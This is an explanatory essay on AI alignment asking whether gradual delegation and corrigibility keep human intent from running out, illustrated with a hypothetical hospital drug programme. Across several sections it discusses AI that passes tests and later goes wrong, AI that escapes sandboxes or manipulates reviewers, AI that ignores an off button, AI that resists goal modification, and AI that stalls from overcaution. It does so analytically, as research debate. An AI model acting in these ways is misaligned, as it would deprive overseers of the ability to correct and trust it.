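# Delegating to AI Step by Step: Does It Keep Human Intent from Running Out?

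## What does it mean for human intent to run out?

Delegation means handing a task or a decision to someone else. Economists call the party who hands it over the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. A patient delegates to a surgeon, a company's owners delegate to a manager, and a legislature delegates to the agency that writes detailed regulations. People now delegate to AI systems as well, and much research on AI safety concerns an old question about delegation, which is whether the agent will do what the principal wants.

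Human intent is what the principal wants done, including wishes the principal left unstated but would confirm if asked. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what we want it to do. This definition concerns motive, so an assistant who buys apples in the sincere belief that the employer wants them is aligned, even if the employer turns out not to. Christiano deliberately separated the problem of getting a system to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out what the right thing is.

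A preference is narrower than intent. It ranks one option against another. Rational choice theory, the standard economic model of decision-making, treats a person's preferences as complete, meaning that for any two outcomes x and y, the person ranks x at least as high as y, or y at least as high as x. If the preferences also meet a few consistency conditions, a single function U can represent them, with U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when the person ranks x at least as high as y. Many methods for training AI on human feedback assume such a function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that real preferences are incomplete, change over time and depend on context, and that people construct them from reasons and values.

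Intent runs out when the principal has no settled wish about a choice that the agent must make. Stronger AI models should understand instructions, and the purposes behind them, better than weak ones do, which is one reason for optimism about them. But following human intent perfectly makes a model safer only where there is intent to follow. Otherwise, the model's own dispositions, the accidents of its training, or the way it happened to describe the options determines the choice. Stronger models could also make such choices more common, because they can produce medicines and institutions that nobody has formed a view about.

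### Dai's problem and distribution shift

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, described the problem in 2018. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training examples, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. He argued that even an AI that sincerely tried to help could give people power so quickly, or put them in circumstances so unfamiliar, that their moral development would fall behind. Their values would then no longer apply, or would give nearly random answers.

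The technical name for this kind of change is distribution shift, a move from the situations in which someone formed a judgement to situations unlike them. For example, suppose a pharmacy machine uses a simple classifier to tell two kinds of tablet apart by width. In its training examples, drug A's tablets measure 6 to 8 millimetres and drug B's measure 10 to 12. The classifier learns a boundary at 9 millimetres, and gives the probability that a tablet of width x is drug B as 1/(1 + e^(−2(x − 9))). It sorts every training example correctly. But if the machine receives a 20-millimetre vitamin capsule, which is neither drug, the formula gives a probability above 99.9999999% that it is drug B, higher than for any real drug B tablet.

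More tablets of the same two kinds would not have helped. Suppose the rule were instead that anything between 9 and 13 millimetres is drug B and everything else is drug A. This rule fits the examples equally well but gives the opposite answer for the capsule. The examples give no basis for choosing between the two rules outside the range they cover.

Moral judgement may have the same structure. Someone who wants to maximise happiness, someone who follows a religious code and someone who believes in strict individual rights will agree that one should give to charity and not rob the poor. In extreme cases they disagree completely, and the first may recommend filling the universe with whatever creature feels the most pleasure for its size. People who have only faced ordinary cases cannot tell from them which theory their own values follow.

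Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a political example in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018). If people could exist as software, one person could make millions of copies of themselves and, under a rule of one vote each, decide every election. Shah thought this outcome seemed bad, but he also thought that people's present commitment to equality probably implied it, and that they had not thought it through. He described the difficulty in two ways. If a person's "values" include what they would want in every possible environment, then people are largely ignorant of their own values. If the word covers only what guides them in the environment they live in, they know their values fairly well, but those values will change, and someone has to explain how an AI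 should handle this. Shah thought that everyday speech uses the word in the narrower way.

How far the comparison with machine learning goes was disputed from the start. Christiano, replying to Dai, readily agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, and asked what else the analogy contained. Dai answered that he had once thought people have something like software bugs, which show up in rare edge cases, but now thought they behave sensibly only in a small region with no clear border, and badly in most situations outside it. We can't infer the size of that region from the analogy, but it matters because AI systems will seldom carry people outside the region if it is large.

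Another participant questioned whether values can fail in this way. The classifier is wrong about the capsule because there is a fact about what the capsule is, but a person's values are their own standard, so it is unclear what would make them wrong. This participant expected to be indifferent between two utterly alien situations, and thought that any later change of mind would come from knowing more about the situations, not from a change in values. On this view, lack of knowledge also explains why it is hard to choose between spending on schools and spending on hospitals, since nobody can predict the results well enough.

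Dai replied that some values are plainly more arbitrary than others. If a cosmic ray struck someone's brain and left them with a new desire, few people would give that desire the same authority as one with a considered justification, and Dai thought random extrapolations from familiar cases were closer to the cosmic-ray desire. He also suggested that values apply to people's mental models of the world, not directly to the world, so when a situation is too alien for someone to model, their values have nothing to apply to. This suggestion partly supports the critic, since failing to build a model is partly a lack of knowledge. Neither it nor the argument over the word "values" answers the practical question of which gaps in a principal's wishes better information would fill.

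Dai thought that researchers had neglected the whole subject. Seven years later, the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page, an index of posts on a site for alignment researchers, was still a stub, and Dai had written four of its seven posts. Shah thought at the time that the silence might mean less, since people who agree with a post tend not to comment. He guessed that most researchers would say in private that the problem was worth thinking about.

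### Four cases in one hospital network

Suppose a hospital network puts an AI system in charge of its drug programme. The system buys medicines, keeps the list of what doctors may prescribe, and shares out scarce stock. The network's medical board is the principal. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes how the AI developer Anthropic's Claude models should behave, uses "principals" in much this way, for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes principals from people whose interests count but who do not give the instructions, such as the patients in this example.

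Sometimes the board holds a wish that nobody wrote down. The system finds a cheaper supplier for a heart drug, but the new tablets look almost exactly like a sleeping pill already on the wards. No instruction forbids look-alike tablets, yet every pharmacist on the board would immediately object to them. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to watch for such wishes, which they call "background desiderata" and define as implicit standards that a user might not mention even when describing their goals. For instance, a programmer who wants a bug fixed assumes the code will stay in the same programming language. An agent can satisfy such wishes by understanding people well, and better models should violate them less often.

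In another case, the system cannot infer what the board wants, but the board can say so immediately. One hospital is about to run short of an antibiotic for two weeks, and the system could cover the gap from the emergency reserve. Whether it should depends on how the board weighs this shortage against a worse one later. The chief pharmacist remembers last winter and tells the system to leave the reserve alone. Bringing a decision to a person before acting is called escalation, and here it solves the problem completely, as long as the question arrives in time and reaches someone who can speak for the board.

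Now suppose the system develops a drug that prevents a common form of dementia if taken from the age of thirty, but also dulls the capacity for grief. Should doctors offer it routinely? The board has no view. Its members have never met anyone who has lived for decades with a muted sense of loss, and they lack the words for what such a person would be missing. If the system asks, they may answer because they are used to giving answers, but the answer will not report a wish they already had. They might form one later, after a trial, long conversations with the first patients and their families, and some argument about what grief is for. Refusing the drug until then is not a safe choice, since it leaves some patients with a dementia they could have avoided.

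Finally, the board has no stable wish on some choices even though it understands the facts. Sixty patients have a fatal infection, and the network can afford one of two plans. Under plan A, exactly twenty patients survive. Under plan B, there is a one-in-three chance that all sixty survive and a two-in-three chance that none does. Both plans save twenty patients on average. The board may well prefer plan A if the system describes it as saving twenty patients, but may prefer plan B if the system describes plan A as letting forty die. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count it among the systematic ways people depart from the rational-choice model.

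A system that learns preferences from choices can miss the instability. A common model in machine learning, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability that a person chooses option c proportional to exp(β E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, the log-odds equal β times the difference in expected utility. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the board choose plan A when the question mentions survivors and 40% choose it when the question mentions deaths. The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 under the first wording and ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41 under the second. A system that pools equal numbers of votes from each wording gets 60% support for plan A, or log-odds of about 0.41. It would infer a mild preference for plan A, although the board showed no such preference under either wording. The system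 could also raise or lower the estimate just by using one wording more often.

Hardly anyone disputes that a good agent should ask about the antibiotic reserve. The disagreement is over the grief-dulling drug and the sixty patients, and how often a wish that looks unstable has simply yet to form. An optimist can say that the board, once shown both descriptions of plan A side by side, will notice that they are equivalent and settle on an answer that survives rewording. That may be right for the sixty patients, but it is harder to be confident about the grief-dulling drug. One could in principle give the same question to several boards, let each hear the arguments in a different order, and see whether they reach the same answer. If they did, it would be reasonable to say that the wish already existed. If each board adopted the view of the first persuasive speaker it heard, further reflection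 would produce an answer without showing that anyone had wanted it beforehand.

### Can explicit reasoning fill the gap?

Shah argued for reflection in the comments on Dai's post. He thought the analogy between people and classifiers was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they know, which should help them notice when a situation is fooling them. He fully expected quick, intuitive value judgements to be badly wrong outside present-day conditions, but it was not obvious to him that slow, explicit judgements would be.

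Dai granted that explicit reasoning might converge on correct judgements, given enough time and discussion with friendly people. But he said that it goes wrong very often in the short and medium run, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever reach the right answer. He also thought that, just as some inputs fool classifiers, there are probably arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Shah agreed on balance, but said that explicit reasoning has historically worked well in environments far from those of our ancestors, whereas the inputs that fool image classifiers are often barely different from the training data.

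That record is impressive, but most of it comes from questions of fact. Descendants of hunter-gatherers worked out the orbits of planets and the causes of infection, and when they reasoned badly, a prediction failed and somebody noticed. A board that reasons badly about the grief-dulling drug may get no such correction, because thirty years on, the drug will have left the patients best placed to report its effects less able to feel the loss. Shah's evidence therefore supports trusting reasoning about what the drug will do more than reasoning about whether its effects are acceptable.

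Another commenter on Dai's ideas argued, contrary to Shah's side of the debate, that reflection is the unsafe part and low-level instinct is the safeguard, because people object on gut feeling when a grand theory of society implies that a whole class of people should be killed. Dai answered that people acquire their instincts from a narrow range of experience. He gave the example of a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut it down? What if the player saves the game first but never intends to resume it? What if identical creatures exist in other copies of the game? Instinct offers little help with these questions, and refusing ever to shut the game down could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

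Dai later settled on a more balanced view, in which intuition and explicit reasoning check each other and a person feels confused when the two disagree. He listed limits to this check. Both can err in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want to believe. A person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. And someone who correctly notices their confusion still has to decide what to do. He thought the check was good enough against most manipulation by other people, with exceptions such as cults and Nazism, but doubted that it would work against a much stronger optimiser.

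An obvious rule for the AI is to avoid drastic, irreversible steps until its principals have made up their minds. In a related discussion of Christiano's definition, a critic objected that the rule presupposes the values the principals have yet to settle. Almost nothing can be undone in every respect, so we call an action reversible when we can undo the part that matters. If the hospital network pauses the dementia drug for a year, the board can restart the programme, but it cannot undo the harm to a patient who falls ill in the eleventh month. The rule works well when people are unsure about small things and agree on which losses are grave. It gives much less guidance when they are unsure how grave the loss is, as with grief.

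Asking also becomes harder in these cases. Dai worried that an AI would face choices it could not settle by itself and would not know how to ask about them without changing the values in question. An AI that was too cautious would stall or make many poor choices because they seemed safe, while one that was not cautious enough might corrupt its principal's values despite trying hard not to. The hospital system would have to explain the grief-dulling drug to the board somehow, and a board with no prior wish would have little to judge the explanation by. In the interview, Shah still preferred to build AIs that do what people currently want and then make sure the systems evolve along with the people. Optimists about delegation have developed that preference into a fuller reply, in which people hand over decisions in small steps, answer questions as they arise and form new wishes along the way.

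## How does the optimists' reply go?

The reply combines arguments that different people have made, often about different problems. As a single argument, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People already hand decisions to experts whose work they cannot check, and the results are good enough that they keep doing it.
2. AI systems gain abilities in steps, so each new system is only somewhat more capable than one people already know.
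3. When a system reaches a choice that its principal has not settled, it can ask before acting.
4. People learn from answering and from living with the results, so their concepts and wishes develop along with the systems.
5. Human intent therefore never fails all at once. Some choices are always unsettled, but people can deal with them as they come.

In the hospital network, ordinary delegation covers the case of the look-alike tablets. The medical board never checked every purchase its human buyers made. It relied on them to know what any pharmacist would object to, and it accepted occasional mistakes because the alternative was to buy the medicines itself. Asking covers the antibiotic reserve, because the chief pharmacist has an answer ready. But the board has no wish about the grief-dulling drug for the system to guess or ask about, so only the claim that wishes develop applies. That claim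 may also cover the sixty patients, but if the board's answer keeps changing with the wording, the optimists can only suggest asking again.

Gradual progress solves none of the four cases by itself, but it keeps the number of hard cases low. A board that has to review one grief-dulling drug in a year can run a trial, talk to the first patients and change its mind, but if it had to review forty in a month, it would have to approve or refuse most of them before it had learned anything.

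The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because intent that never fails all at once could still fail a little at a time if nobody notices the small losses. So the optimists need some reason to think that people or systems will notice and repair them.

### Small steps and correction

The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) gives a detailed version of the claim about steps. It responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing pessimists about AI, who argue that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would almost certainly kill everyone. The writer considered an AI takeover plausible but not almost certain.

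In one version of the writer's plan, developers first train AI agents on research tasks that would take a human expert twelve months, and check that the agents follow instructions. They then have these agents build a system that people can trust with twenty-four-month tasks. The weaker agents can supervise the stronger one by working together, or by testing it on questions whose answers only they have, such as forecasts of events that have already happened. The stronger system then builds a successor that people can trust in other fields, such as diplomacy, and the process repeats, so no generation has to supervise anything much more capable than itself.

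One objection is that cutting a huge distribution shift into many small ones only hides it. The writer replied that the labour available for checking grows with capability, so the large shift never occurs. A critic in the comments answered that the first step already assumes a trustworthy AI, which is the point in dispute. The writer agreed that somebody has to align the first system, but thought this was notably easier than building one people could trust with unlimited power.

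Smaller steps help if the risk per step shrinks faster than the step does. Suppose each step carries a 1% chance that the system stops doing what its principals want, and nobody ever corrects it. The chance that the system still does what they want after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If steps a tenth the size each carry a tenth of the risk, covering the same ground takes 1,000 steps at 0.1% each, and the chance is still about 37%. But if halving a step cuts its risk to a quarter, it takes 200 steps at 0.25% each, and the chance rises to about 61%.

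Correction makes a much bigger difference. Let p be the chance that an intact chain is lost at a given step, and r the chance that a lost chain is recovered. If s is the share of chains intact now, the share after the next step is (1 − p)s + r(1 − s). The share settles at r/(p + r), where losses balance recoveries. With p = 1% and r = 20%, that is 0.20/0.21, or about 95%, however long the chain becomes. But if r falls to 1%, the share settles at only half, and if r falls to 0.1%, at about 9%.

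Some losses may be impossible to repair. One commentator compared a corrigible AI (one that keeps people informed, accepts correction and leaves them in control) to a space probe that engineers can reach only by radio. As long as the probe accepts new programs by radio, they can fix its other software faults from the ground. If they accidentally upload a program that makes it stop accepting them, they can never fix anything again. Suppose one loss in ten is irreparable and each of the others has a 20% chance of being recovered at each step, as before. Then about 87% of chains are intact after 100 steps, but only about 37% after 1,000, and the share keeps falling towards zero.

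These rates are only illustrations, but they show that the reply depends on correction, and that small steps matter mainly because people can spot and repair a small change more easily than a large one. When each generation checks the next, the 20% also has to come from people or other AI systems outside the chain who notice the problem, because a system that has stopped doing what people want may be a poor judge of its successor.

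The calculation also assumes that there is an intent to return to. A perfectly faithful chain of systems would preserve the hospital board's wish about look-alike tablets through a thousand generations, but it could not preserve a wish about the grief-dulling drug, because the board had none when the chain began.

### Christiano's corrigible agent

Christiano argued that much of the correction could come from the agent itself. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he wrote that he wanted AI systems to help him find out whether he had built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed, clarify his preferences and keep effective control of his resources. He called an agent with these properties corrigible. Other researchers had often discussed corrigibility in terms of narrow behaviour, such as respecting an off switch.

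Christiano proposed what he called act-based agents, which consider what their overseer (the person supervising them) wants in the short term. This includes being able to correct the agent, so the agent will be corrigible without any special machinery if the overseer prefers that. It turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it to turn off. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had argued that almost all systems will protect their goals from modification. Christiano thought act-based agents were generally an exception, since overseers also have preferences about whether their agents do this.

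He had a reason for not aiming at long-term values. Suppose the hospital system tries to maximise patients' lifetime health, and accepts correction only because it usually serves that goal. If the system is convinced that the grief-dulling drug is good for patients, it has a reason to keep the board from interfering, so a slight error about what the board values has set it against the board. An act-based system only needs to know that the board wants to be asked.

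This reply is strong when applied to missing intent. The board may have no view about muted grief, but it does have one about who should decide whether doctors offer the drug, and the system can follow that wish while the board is still forming a view about grief. Christiano also thought that such wishes are easy to learn, since a model of people needn't be very accurate to predict that they dislike being lied to or want a robot to stop when they press the off button. He expected more capable agents to predict such things better.

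Christiano's "approval-directed" agent, a kind of act-based agent, chooses actions by predicting how its overseer would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did this?" Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes this design using an overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Hugh need not be as clever as Arthur. He can, at least hypothetically, use powerful computers, many assistants, hindsight and a lot of time to rate each small decision. As Arthur improves, it can help Hugh oversee it, advise him on how to define a better overseer, or oversee a more powerful successor.

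Christiano's most influential claim was that an agent close enough to corrigible would help to make itself more so. Most agents would want to build successors that share their own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences would persist or grow. A corrigible agent wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences, even if its own picture of them is wrong, because it knows that the overseer would want the picture to improve. Developers would therefore not need to make an agent perfectly corrigible at the start. Christiano called this range of good enough starting points a basin of attraction. He admitted that some small changes to a mind could still push it out of the basin, and said that the task was to design agents for which such changes are unlikely.

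Yudkowsky doubted that corrigibility is so easy to learn and, according to Christiano, suggested that this was a very human-centred idea of what is easy. Christiano replied that, given a description of a plan, judging whether someone is being misled is objectively a fairly easy prediction compared with devising the deception. An agent clever enough to construct an elaborate lie should be able to recognise it as a lie. This is persuasive when the agent is deliberately planning to deceive. It helps less with the grief-dulling drug, where there may be no deception to detect, because the system may have several honest ways to explain the drug, each of which leads the board to a different view.

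Yudkowsky also argued that people shouldn't rely on corrigibility unless they can state it simply enough to check it formally. Otherwise, an AI that seemed corrigible while it was weaker than people might reconsider the principle once it became more intelligent and behave in extreme ways. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons, so the agent would not treat it as a principle to reconsider. But he conceded that an agent that learns to be corrigible can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and that his argument mostly applied to situations like those in training. He thought the most plausible remedy was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system misbehave and train it on them.

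### Whose idea of control?

The proposal assumes that the user's wish to stay in control is settled even when their other wishes are not. In a later exchange, Dai asked what Christiano meant by short-term preferences. He suspected that Christiano used the term narrowly when arguing that the agents would be safe (they do only what the user would recognise as sensible) and broadly when arguing that they could compete with other AIs (they gain influence on the user's behalf).

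Christiano replied that he meant the preferences a person would have, after reflection, about the near future. For example, a person might want to make money and stay in control of the company that earns it, with the details left to the agent. He said the argument made no sense on the other reading, because users often cannot tell whether they are in control.

This answers the charge of ambiguity but brings back the original difficulty. If the hospital board cannot tell whether it controls the drug programme, the system has to predict what the board would count as control after enough reflection. Dai pointed out that an AI might predict that its user, on reflection, would want it to keep running, and then ignore the user pressing the off button. Christiano replied that "corrigible" did not simply mean "satisfying preferences on reflection", and that it might be wise to enforce corrigibility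 in every case, whatever the user would prefer on reflection. Dai objected that an AI could learn correctly that its user wants to be in control and still learn the wrong way to extrapolate the user's reflection. Christiano agreed that the AI must still be trying to do the right thing, which has no clear definition, and said that this seemed the main way to fail.

Enforcing corrigibility in every case is the more promising option when intent runs out, because the system can obey an order from the board to stop without forecasting the board's considered views. But the rule doesn't cover what the system should tell the board beforehand, which may determine whether the board ever gives the order.

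### Does the basin hold?

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, criticized the basin idea in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compared developing a corrigible AI to building a new kind of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear but can be tested only on a lake. The builder can find and fix leaks and drag on the lake, but tests there won't reveal that rusted bolts will break under storm stress. To prevent such failures, the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

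In Gillen's analogy, the storm is the situation after an AI has helped run ten large research projects, designed improvements to itself that engineers approved, and thought deeply about why it does what it does. Developers can test the AI before then and repair the faults they see, but he expected them to run out of visible faults long before they had fixed the important ones. Machine learning makes this worse, because the easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, and nobody knows whether this also removes the cause. In the calculation above, Gillen thinks the recovery rate is high at first and then falls close to zero.

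Gillen considered whether developers could make the change slowly, testing and repairing throughout, but thought this would help little because an AI more capable than human researchers could recognise the tests and pass them. He concluded that the step-by-step route is almost guaranteed to fail. He based that estimate on imagining, in detail, ways for an AI to pass every test and later go wrong, and he acknowledged that this could bias him in either direction. The exercise is better evidence that undetected faults are possible than that they are nearly certain.

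The ship analogy also leaves out the feature that Christiano's argument relies on, which is that a corrigible AI, unlike a ship, might report its own faults. Gillen answered that the AI would be in the same position as its developers, speculating about conditions that neither had met. A commenter asked why the AI couldn't enter the new conditions, notice the first signs of trouble and report them. Gillen agreed that this could happen but thought that most such changes would be abrupt, just as someone who notices that they don't endorse a habit usually notices at once. The commenter replied that people often lose their religious faith in stages, with suspicions along the way. Gillen accepted the comparison, likened the developers to a pastor who tries to catch each doubt, and said that this sometimes works.

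But the commenter also said that if the religion is false, it would be unhealthy for someone to take every doubt to a pastor and be talked out of it. This matters when intent runs out, because the pastor's corrections are good only if the pastor is right, and the hospital board has no settled view of grief to correct the system towards.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, shared the hope for a basin but thought that corrigibility would not emerge automatically from satisfying people's short-term preferences. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) proposed making corrigibility the AI's overriding goal, which means empowering its designated principals to guide, correct and control it. Harms, who first proposed the idea in 2024, later said that Gillen had persuaded him that the basin picture hides a serious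 difficulty. A design can behave almost corrigibly and still need an entirely different architecture to become fully corrigible, so getting close may not help an engineer reach the target.

Harms also withdrew a formula he had proposed for measuring how much power a person has. The formula subtracted the value of one imagined case from the value of another, so an AI could raise the score by making the subtracted case worse. That case turned out to be the ordinary one, in which people's actions match their values, so the AI would have had a reason to ruin the world whenever people acted on their values. None of the other researchers who read his work seem to have noticed the flaw. The failure makes Yudkowsky's demand for a formal check look difficult to meet. It also fits Christiano's expectation that nobody would find a simple and useful formula, but without one, developers have to rely on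 learned corrigibility, which is weakest on unfamiliar inputs.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, examined the overseer's role in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's scheme for training stronger agents with the help of weaker ones.) Approval-directed agents have an attractive defence against manipulation. They choose plans by how their overseer would rate them now rather than afterwards, so a plan to win approval by brainwashing the overseer gets a low score. But an AI would need billions or trillions of such ratings, so it has to rely on a learned imitation of the overseer, which may be wrong. The imitation is also limited to what the overseer knows. If the AI considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances" (a phrase Byrnes made up), the overseer can't approve or disapprove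 because they don't know what it means.

Byrnes thought that part of the idea might survive. Someone who admires an honest person may avoid lying because they imagine that person's disapproval. A string theorist can care what a dead religious figure would think of their conduct, even though the figure could not judge their equations. Byrnes offered this as a case study and said he did not know whether it would lead to a safe design. Dai objected that nothing would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is actually good. Still, the example suggests that people could guide how an AI behaves in areas where they have no wishes about the outcome. The hospital board could insist on honesty about the grief-dulling drug without knowing whether it wants the drug.

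A researcher who works on overseeing stronger models makes a related concession in *Alignment is not solved*. Current methods rely on people reading and understanding what models produce. Once people no longer understand models' actions on many tasks, training would feel like improving a score on a test that developers "can't look at and don't fully trust". The researcher's team spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks without clear-cut right answers and made little progress. Questions about what people should want often lack clear-cut right answers too, so the correction the reply needs may be least reliable where intent is missing.

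### Lee's organisations

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects correction to come from organisations. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (2025), he argued that people should not give AI agents much power in the first place. The agents can do routine work while people make the strategic decisions. Anyone who hires someone risks that the person will pursue their own goals, and societies have developed ways to supervise people that work well enough, despite their costs and flaws.

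Lee thought some of these methods would work better on AI than on people. Employers often give staff only the access they need, but a person does many jobs in a week, and strict limits get in the way. With AI, a company can run a separate copy of an agent for each task in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that contains only the files for that task. Lee had tired of approving a coding agent's commands one at a time and preferred such limits.

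The results then go through review. Software companies record every change so that they can undo it. They also run automatic tests, ask an experienced developer to look at the code, and may release it to 1% of users first. Lee saw that people in other fields also have proposals reviewed before anyone acts on them. Architects and engineers draw up a factory's blueprints for company staff, contractors and officials to examine, and medical scientists submit proposals to a review board before they begin a study. Lee expected people to keep demanding proposals they can understand, even from very capable AI.

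The hospital network could use this procedure for the grief-dulling drug. The system would write a proposal, doctors and patients would criticise it, and the board would approve a small trial. People often discover what they want when they see something concrete, as Lee also argued, so review could help the board form a wish as well as express one. A gradual release would help less. Giving the drug to 1% of patients would quickly reveal an allergic reaction, but learning what decades of muted grief are like would take decades.

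Near the end of his essay, Lee wrote that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, or in a "fast takeoff", in which one AI rapidly makes itself more powerful than everyone else. A reader objected that Lee's argument depends on this assumption. A sandbox holds only if the AI cannot hack its way out, and human approval protects people only if the AI cannot talk them into approving its plans. The reader is right about the parts of Lee's system meant to stop a hostile agent. Lee compared deceptive agents to self-interested officials, whom organisations already know how to restrain, but that comparison gets weaker as the agent becomes better than the reviewers at finding flaws in the restraints.

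Other parts of the reply still hold. Lee argued that good decisions need context and values as well as intelligence. A chief executive who looks at a blueprint may remember a goal she forgot to mention, and a contractor may know something from a private conversation. A very intelligent designer could infer much of this, but not a preference that the chief executive will form only after seeing the design. Review would therefore still be useful with an honest superintelligent agent. Lee's organisations would then depend on something like Christiano's corrigibility to make the agent honest.

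Intent can also run out long before anyone builds a superintelligence. A system that could neither escape a sandbox nor manipulate a board might still discover the grief-dulling drug. In cases like this, Lee's assumption doesn't weaken the argument, and his procedure is better than letting the system decide.

### Leaving later problems for later

Shah also told Dai that researchers who hope to make AI safer while making it more capable can leave the failure of human values for later. He thought this approach was far more tractable than solving the whole problem at once, and that people who study safety using current machine-learning systems generally take it. Dai said that this made sense, but that researchers should at least acknowledge that someone will have to solve the problem of human values failing.

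Postponing a problem is reasonable if later people will be better equipped to solve it. They may have more capable AI assistants, and they will have seen actual cases, while we can only invent examples about drugs and hospital boards. Work on a problem that nobody has met could also turn out to be useless. Christiano's basin, if it exists, makes waiting even safer, since an AI that helps its overseers clarify their preferences would help them with this problem when it arises.

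But the reply assumes that safety will keep pace, and Dai's original worry was that it would not. He expected AI, by default, to speed up the invention of new technologies more than progress in understanding how to handle them safely. Shah's proposal describes what researchers should try to do, but gives no reason to think that developers will wait if understanding falls behind.

This damage may also be harder to recognise than other kinds. If an AI system crashes a hospital's computers, the staff will know that something has gone wrong because they still want working computers. But if it gradually changes what people care about, those who inherit the problem may not see it as one. For example, the medical board could postpone its decision about grief and let doctors prescribe the drug in the meantime. When the board returned to the question twenty years later, some of its members might have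 been taking the drug for most of that time.

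## How do people manage experts they cannot check?

The optimists' first premise is true, since people do rely on experts they cannot check. Whether this works well enough depends on how much people lose by it and what limits the loss. If those limits come from features that AI systems lack, we can learn little about AI from human experience with experts.

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, listed things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because its carburettor needed rebuilding. He thought this dependence on experts was rational and unavoidable. A layperson may lack the evidence for a claim, lack the training to gather it, and fail to understand it when an expert explains it, but still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Someone who insisted on checking everything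 personally would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred. Laypeople cannot avoid this dependence by checking the experts first, because they would have to ask other experts and so depend on more people.

Experts also depend on other experts whose work they cannot check. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent roughly fifty person-years collecting the data, which five groups then analysed. He noted that many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper.

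Hardwig thought laypeople may refuse to defer to an expert if they have reason to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He thought such suspicions matter less among fellow experts, who can test each other's arguments and will discover a colleague's bias. So a layperson's trust depends partly on a community that can detect the expert's bias or dishonesty.

Hardwig also restricted his argument to claims for which there is evidence. The hospital board could defer to pharmacologists on how strongly the dementia drug dulls grief. But his argument gives the board no reason to defer on whether to accept that effect, because the board has not yet formed a wish that evidence could reveal.

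### Choosing between experts

Deferring to experts is harder when they disagree. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence a layperson could use to decide whom to trust: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as degrees and licences, signs of bias, and past record.

A layperson usually can't judge an expert's premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while another leaves several unanswered. Goldman counted this as some evidence of greater expertise, but warned that a polished debater can give the same impression. This risk is greater with language models, which can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection, sound or not.

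Bias is often easier to spot. Goldman cited a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The hospital board could likewise ask who built its AI system and what else they sell. The answers would not reveal a bias that the system picked up in training, unintended by its developer.

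Agreement can mislead, because experts may be copying each other. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as the guru. He showed this with probability. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts each believing it. Hearing that both believe H should multiply a layperson's odds on H by

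P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H).

The left-hand fraction is the weight of X's opinion alone, and the right-hand fraction is what Y's opinion adds. If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether H is true or false, the right-hand fraction equals 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing.

Suppose each expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the layperson starts at even odds. One endorsement multiplies the odds by 4, which raises confidence to 80%. If a second expert judges independently and also endorses the claim, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. Now suppose the experts are two copies of one AI model, and the second repeats the first's answer three-quarters of the time and otherwise judges independently. When the first copy has endorsed a claim, the second will endorse it 95% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false. Its endorsement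 multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.80, raising confidence to about 83%. The three-quarters figure is invented, but any large overlap has a similar effect. Asking a thousand copies shows how consistent the model is, not whether it is right. Models from different companies should share fewer errors, though how many fewer depends on how much their training has in common.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence available to a layperson. Using one requires knowing which past answers were right, but laypeople can sometimes check a claim later that they couldn't judge when it was made. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Someone whose predictions keep coming true must have some special knowledge, even if nobody else understands it.

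An AI system could earn this kind of record on drug interactions or hospital demand, but not on whether the board should want the grief-dulling drug, because no later event will make that answer obvious.

### What clients lose

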